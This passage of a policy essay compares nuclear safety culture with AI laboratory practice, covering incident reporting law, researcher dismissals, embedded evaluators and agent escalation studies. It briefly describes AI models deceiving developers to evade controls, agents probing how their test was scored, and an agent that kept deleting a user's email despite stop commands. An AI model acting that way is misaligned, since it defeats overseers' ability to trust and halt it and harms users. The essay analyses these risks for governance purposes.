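The threshold for reporting matters at least as much as the deadline. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most near misses would fall below that threshold. OpenAI's policy is broader. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the company says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. An employee who disagrees with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior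 leadership. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no shared standard for disclosure.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks, and must send anyone who uses it monthly updates, the kind of feedback INSAG wanted for nuclear workers. The act bars retaliation against these employees for reporting serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. New York's act concentrates on safety frameworks and incident reports, so employees there depend largely on general whistleblower law.

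Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak, METR's technical contact during its investigation, wrote that the company fired him over how he communicated with METR and gave no details. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her job and could not get the IT department to remove it.

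OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

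The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A laboratory has to protect secrets, and people who work on safety can mishandle them like anyone else. But the three warned that their dismissal was already making former colleagues afraid to speak, and it could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate. At a nuclear plant, employees who allege retaliation can take their case to the Department of Labor, and the NRC can require the company to explain how it will prevent others from being intimidated. SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak for talking to METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman on 31 October to protect whistleblowers.

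### Inspectors by invitation

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners that regulators station at large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research and two interpretability companies, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Neither arrangement gives evaluators the full editorial control that the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories wanted, though both go well beyond METR's six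 days at OpenAI in the summer.

These evaluators resemble resident inspectors in where they work and what they can see, but they have no legal power. An NRC inspector who finds a serious problem can start a process that ends in a fine or a shutdown, while METR can publish its findings within the agreed limits but relies on others to act on them.

Oversight inside the companies is harder to judge. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company denied disbanding the team and said the leaders responsible for those risks all report to Jain. Either arrangement could work. INSAG asked whether the people who scrutinise safety can reach senior management without going through those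 responsible for output.

In a voluntary accord signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to meet a White House deadline of 31 December for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

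### Grading a culture from its paperwork

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

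In governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. Three of the four indicators in this area concern whistleblowing: how openly a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and track record.

Several of the index's recommendations concern who can stop a release. It advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The index also advised OpenAI to assess a model's risks before wide internal use rather than after. OpenAI's new review before staff use may partly address this.

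The grades are already out of date because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack, the pauses, the dismissals and the arrival of embedded evaluators. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a compromise between a B and a D.

A bigger difficulty is that documents reveal little about what happens to an employee who speaks up. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the index found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. That case came to light because of a public dispute. A company whose staff are too frightened to complain could have a cleaner record, just as a nuclear plant may log few near misses because its staff don't report them.

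The survey has a similar weakness, because the companies answer it themselves. Morrow and colleagues at least questioned reactor workers rather than their employers. A company describing its own whistleblowing policy has more reason to give a flattering answer than a worker does.

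## Does the comparison between reactors and AI hold?

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are about bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Lessons about reactor safety culture and incident reporting belong to the last area, which Hatz describes as relatively new and "quite optimistic".

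Hatz defends nuclear comparisons against the charge that AI is too different. She argues that people can draw concepts from them, learn which approaches failed and begin to consider ambitious proposals, even if the two fields are not very alike. She acknowledges that copying a practice requires a closer likeness. Anyone who wants laboratories to work as reactor operators do therefore cannot rely on her defence, and has to show that the practices would work in a laboratory.

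In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) make some well-known criticisms of the comparison: AI has no hard line between civil and military use, dozens of firms develop it, and software crosses borders far less visibly than reactors and centrifuges do. These are good reasons to doubt a non-proliferation treaty for AI, but they don't affect whether an engineer should report a mistake. Klyman and Piliero themselves want governments to require risk assessments before companies deploy advanced models.

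Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a chief executive's power to release a model. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power, but notes that harm from a model comes later, through the people who use it. Her article also discusses nuclear safety, but this comparison concerns weapons.

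### Engineering without a specification

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI once called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. Byrnes (2026) responds to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built instruments that had to function inside the Sun's corona. They knew exactly what each instrument should do and what conditions it would face. They understood it well enough to predict from its parts that it would work, and they tested those predictions against measurements.

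Byrnes argues that nobody can specify in advance what artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, if AGI means AI able to found and run an innovative company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written down how he should run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it would do things that nobody had specified.

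A former ExxonMobil engineer raises a related problem in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025 as the author's own view. Industrial engineers estimate how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. A well-run refinery routinely accepts, very roughly, a one in 10,000 chance per year that a given hazard kills someone. Engineers can base such figures on years of failure records and causal models, whereas AI laboratories have benchmarks. The author knew of no major laboratory that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

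Both writers are right about the practices that depend on prediction. Much of what reactor operators do does not, however.

| Nuclear practice | What it depends on | Can a laboratory do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within safe operating limits | Knowing where danger begins | Only for simple limits, such as no internet access |
| Estimating the chance of an accident | Failure records and causal models | Poorly |
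| Finding root causes | Being able to explain a failure afterwards | Better for failed controls than for a model's behaviour |
| Reporting errors and near misses | Staff who notice them and feel safe saying so | Yes |
| Stopping when unsure | Authority, and a safe state to return to | Yes, in training and testing |
| Independent review | Access, expertise and independence | Yes, though most of the expertise is inside the companies |

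People can report incidents without a theory of how a model works, but they need some agreement about what counts as a hazard. Everyone at a power plant agrees that losing coolant is bad, while AI researchers may disagree about whether a model that cheats on a test is dangerous or just annoying. One recommendation in the literature Hatz reviewed is that developers decide in advance which events to report, so that they at least have that argument before an incident.

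Reactor staff also understood their machines less well than the objection implies, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl showed. Good physics had not prevented surprises, which is why INSAG wanted workers to stop when something unexpected happened. But physics did help engineers establish afterwards what Chernobyl's control rods had done and redesign them, whereas an AI laboratory that corrects one kind of misbehaviour may not know whether it has removed the cause.

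Readers of Byrnes's essay suggested a narrower kind of specification, which lists unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, its designers can treat having the device outside in a thunderstorm as a failure, even if lightning never strikes it. Similarly, a laboratory could treat any route from a test environment to the internet as a failure, whatever the agent does with it.

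Byrnes replies that reliability in one setting does not carry over to another. A car might work 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fail in cold rain. His reply applies most strongly to deployed models and to future, more autonomous systems, and less to a test environment that the laboratory controls. He still calls the engineers' practices the "bare minimum" for getting a new system right the first time, and doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture or time to apply them.

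### Going through the motions

A power plant repeats much the same operations every day, so a good checklist is soon worth the effort of writing it, but a research team may never run the same experiment twice. A safety routine that doesn't fit the team's work can do harm, because it gets people used to ignoring safety routines. If researchers keep meeting steps that make no sense for their work, they will start to skip them, usually without consequence, and may then skip a step that matters.

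The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a rule repeatedly, nothing bad follows, and the departure comes to seem acceptable. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. In the end, those who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

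Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI laboratories are drifting in the same way. They attribute the drift to pressure to produce, past success taken as evidence of safety, warnings that don't reach decision-makers, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. An organisation can complete every safety process and still end in disaster, because the drift happens inside those processes.

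Their evidence comes mainly from three cases: *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose these because investigators documented them thoroughly, and they concede that the cases show how drift works rather than how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including nuclear power, so nuclear safety culture evidently does not make an organisation immune to drift.

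OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking alarms shows how drift might begin. The rule is sensible, but if nearly all the alarms are false, teams will get used to dismissing them quickly. After a hundred dismissals, people will expect anyone who wants to pause to justify it.

The worry about ritual applies most to copying nuclear paperwork and much less to reporting, because a log of skipped steps and dismissed alarms is one of the few ways to see drift while it is happening. A team that finds a procedure useless can then change it openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

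The remedies Barkett and colleagues recommend are close to nuclear practice anyway. They want safety staff outside the chain of command responsible for launches, written answers to safety objections, and anonymous, no-fault incident reports. They also want companies to treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof of safety, so that each more capable model needs its own evidence. But a laboratory that copied the whole nuclear rulebook would adopt an approach that British reactor operators and their regulator now say has become too procedural.

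### Culture is not software

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) believe that AI developers have much to learn from past disasters, but they object to treating safety culture as a component. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system to install. On this view, culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. It affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but does not carry them out. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but the decision will stand only if the airline is willing to accept the consequences.

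One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and accurately found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The result threatened the bank's growth, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

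Appointing official sceptics does not solve the problem. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew it was an exercise. They conclude that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. They add that an organisation should agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, because otherwise critics have to win the same argument each time.

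This is a good argument against slogans and training days, but a weaker one against the nuclear model, because INSAG's advice to companies was largely about power and incentives, including managers' pay and whom the safety unit reports to. A laboratory can change those things, though it cannot be sure what culture will result. American reactor operators also had help from a regulator, an insurance pool and one another's inspectors.

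Outsiders who grade culture can make the error Silbey describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows a scale from safety research that runs from "pathological" organisations, marked by blame and denial, to "generative" ones. It advises auditors to look beyond written policies and ask whether a company searches for hidden faults before they cause an incident. That is the right thing to look for, but grading companies on the scale is riskier, because a company that wants a better grade may learn to look generative.

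### Hostages who can change sides

In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies. Their customers could not switch providers, so a utility lost little business by telling others about its mistakes. AI companies compete for the same customers and replace their models within months, often before anyone has fully learned from the last one. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that competition is preventing AI safety. It cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee on new models, saying it had not felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors pressed ahead.

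AI developers also feel less of the danger they create. Reactor operators work beside the reactor and often live nearby, and people tend to take a hazard more seriously when it could hurt them. The July attack hit Hugging Face, not the OpenAI staff running the test. An AI catastrophe on the scale some researchers fear would harm the developers too, but that prospect is so remote that it has little effect on how people work from day to day.

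Bhardwaj argues that AI companies, like reactor operators, can all be harmed by an accident at one of them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly warned that a single large disaster, which it called "AI's Chernobyl moment", could undermine public trust and stall innovation.

The events of 2026 give this idea modest support. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The White House accord that followed covered six companies, so the others also took on some obligations, although it is unclear how far the attack led to them. These obligations were also light. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

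Reactor operators fear one another's accidents partly because an accident at one plant can lead governments to close others, as Germany did after Fukushima. AI companies in the United States need no operating licence that a government could withdraw. A moderate accident might even help a company's competitors, because worried customers can switch to another model in an afternoon. A catastrophe would probably hurt every company, but an incentive that takes hold only after a catastrophe would do little to prevent it. Even the nuclear industry founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident.

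Self-regulation therefore needs more than a shared fate to work. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, is more hopeful. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but he too wants the government involved. Thomas would use a model from finance, in which the industry writes binding rules under government oversight.

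Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures. Because the members' own money would be at stake, the insurer would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Trout et al. do not expect lawsuits to do this, since courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement rather than an expert investigation. A mutual insurer would resemble the common pool that federal law requires reactor owners to contribute to, except that a reckless AI company could decline to join.

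Competition is the most serious of these objections to an INPO for AI. It matters less for a laboratory's internal practices, because a company benefits from learning about its own near misses whatever its competitors do. But competition can still make it hard for the company to act on what it learns when doing so means a delay.

### When the agent does the job

Unlike an openly released AI model, a reactor can't be copied and run elsewhere, though its radiation can spread a long way, as it did from Chernobyl. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. But Klyman and Piliero note that once a company has released a model openly, it can do very little to prevent misuse, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards with further training. A laboratory's culture can affect whether it releases a model, but not what strangers then do with it.

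An aircraft manufacturer is a better comparison for that decision than a power plant. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing gradually gave the 737 MAX's flight-control software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing judged each change acceptable. The pilots who later could not override the software worked for airlines on other continents.

A newer difficulty is that AI agents now do much of the work inside a laboratory, including writing code, so it matters whether they can have anything like a questioning attitude.

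Researchers can measure whether an agent acts or asks a person when it is unsure, which is one part of safety culture. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) starts from the rule that if a wrong action is *R* times as bad as asking, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/*R*. When a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, that threshold is 75 per cent.

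Researchers gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told each model how accurate it was. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the decision to a human. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when its stated accuracy was about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, reached that point at 91 per cent. Size did not predict caution in the other families either. When the models were not told their accuracy, they overestimated it in about two thirds of the comparisons.

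Training helped a great deal. After the researchers taught a small model to write out the costs before deciding, it chose correctly in all but one case, even on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. Its score fell to about 84 per cent when they removed the hint. Real tasks rarely come with a stated accuracy, and the models in the study were small or are now dated. Still, the result suggests that developers can train an agent to ask for help, provided it has some way of detecting when it needs help.

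A questioning attitude also includes doubts about the task itself, which this experiment did not test. An agent may be confident that a method will work even when it should not use that method. In July, OpenAI's agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, and better estimates of their own accuracy would not obviously have stopped them. Adding more agents also does not bring the benefit of a second operator in a control room, who may notice what the first one missed, because copies of a model may all miss the same thing.

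Assigning a person to watch the agents is a weak substitute. Kroll and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose attention had lapsed. This tends to happen when people monitor a machine that usually works.

The person monitoring an AI agent may also be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes cases in which nobody has time to stop an agent from cases in which the attempt to stop it fails. In one case of the second kind, an agent began deleting a user's email in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. A reactor worker can halt her part of the job by stopping work, but a laboratory's staff need a way to halt an agent that does not depend on its obedience. Controls like OpenAI's 35-second cut-off are meant to provide this.

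People therefore have to ask most of their questions before a run begins. An engineer can ask what the agents have permission to access, whether they could satisfy the instructions in a way nobody wants, and who will read their requests for help overnight. Nuclear workers ordinarily ask the same kinds of questions about a job that someone else will do.

Error reporting also differs between power plants and AI laboratories. MIRI's reviewer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that nobody notices until it is needed. Developers who catch a model deceiving them may be tempted to train it until it passes the test, but that can teach it to deceive more skilfully, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. Punishing plant workers who report errors has a similar effect, but managers can promise to stop. A laboratory has to correct its models,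 and nobody yet knows how to do that without any risk of teaching them to hide their mistakes.
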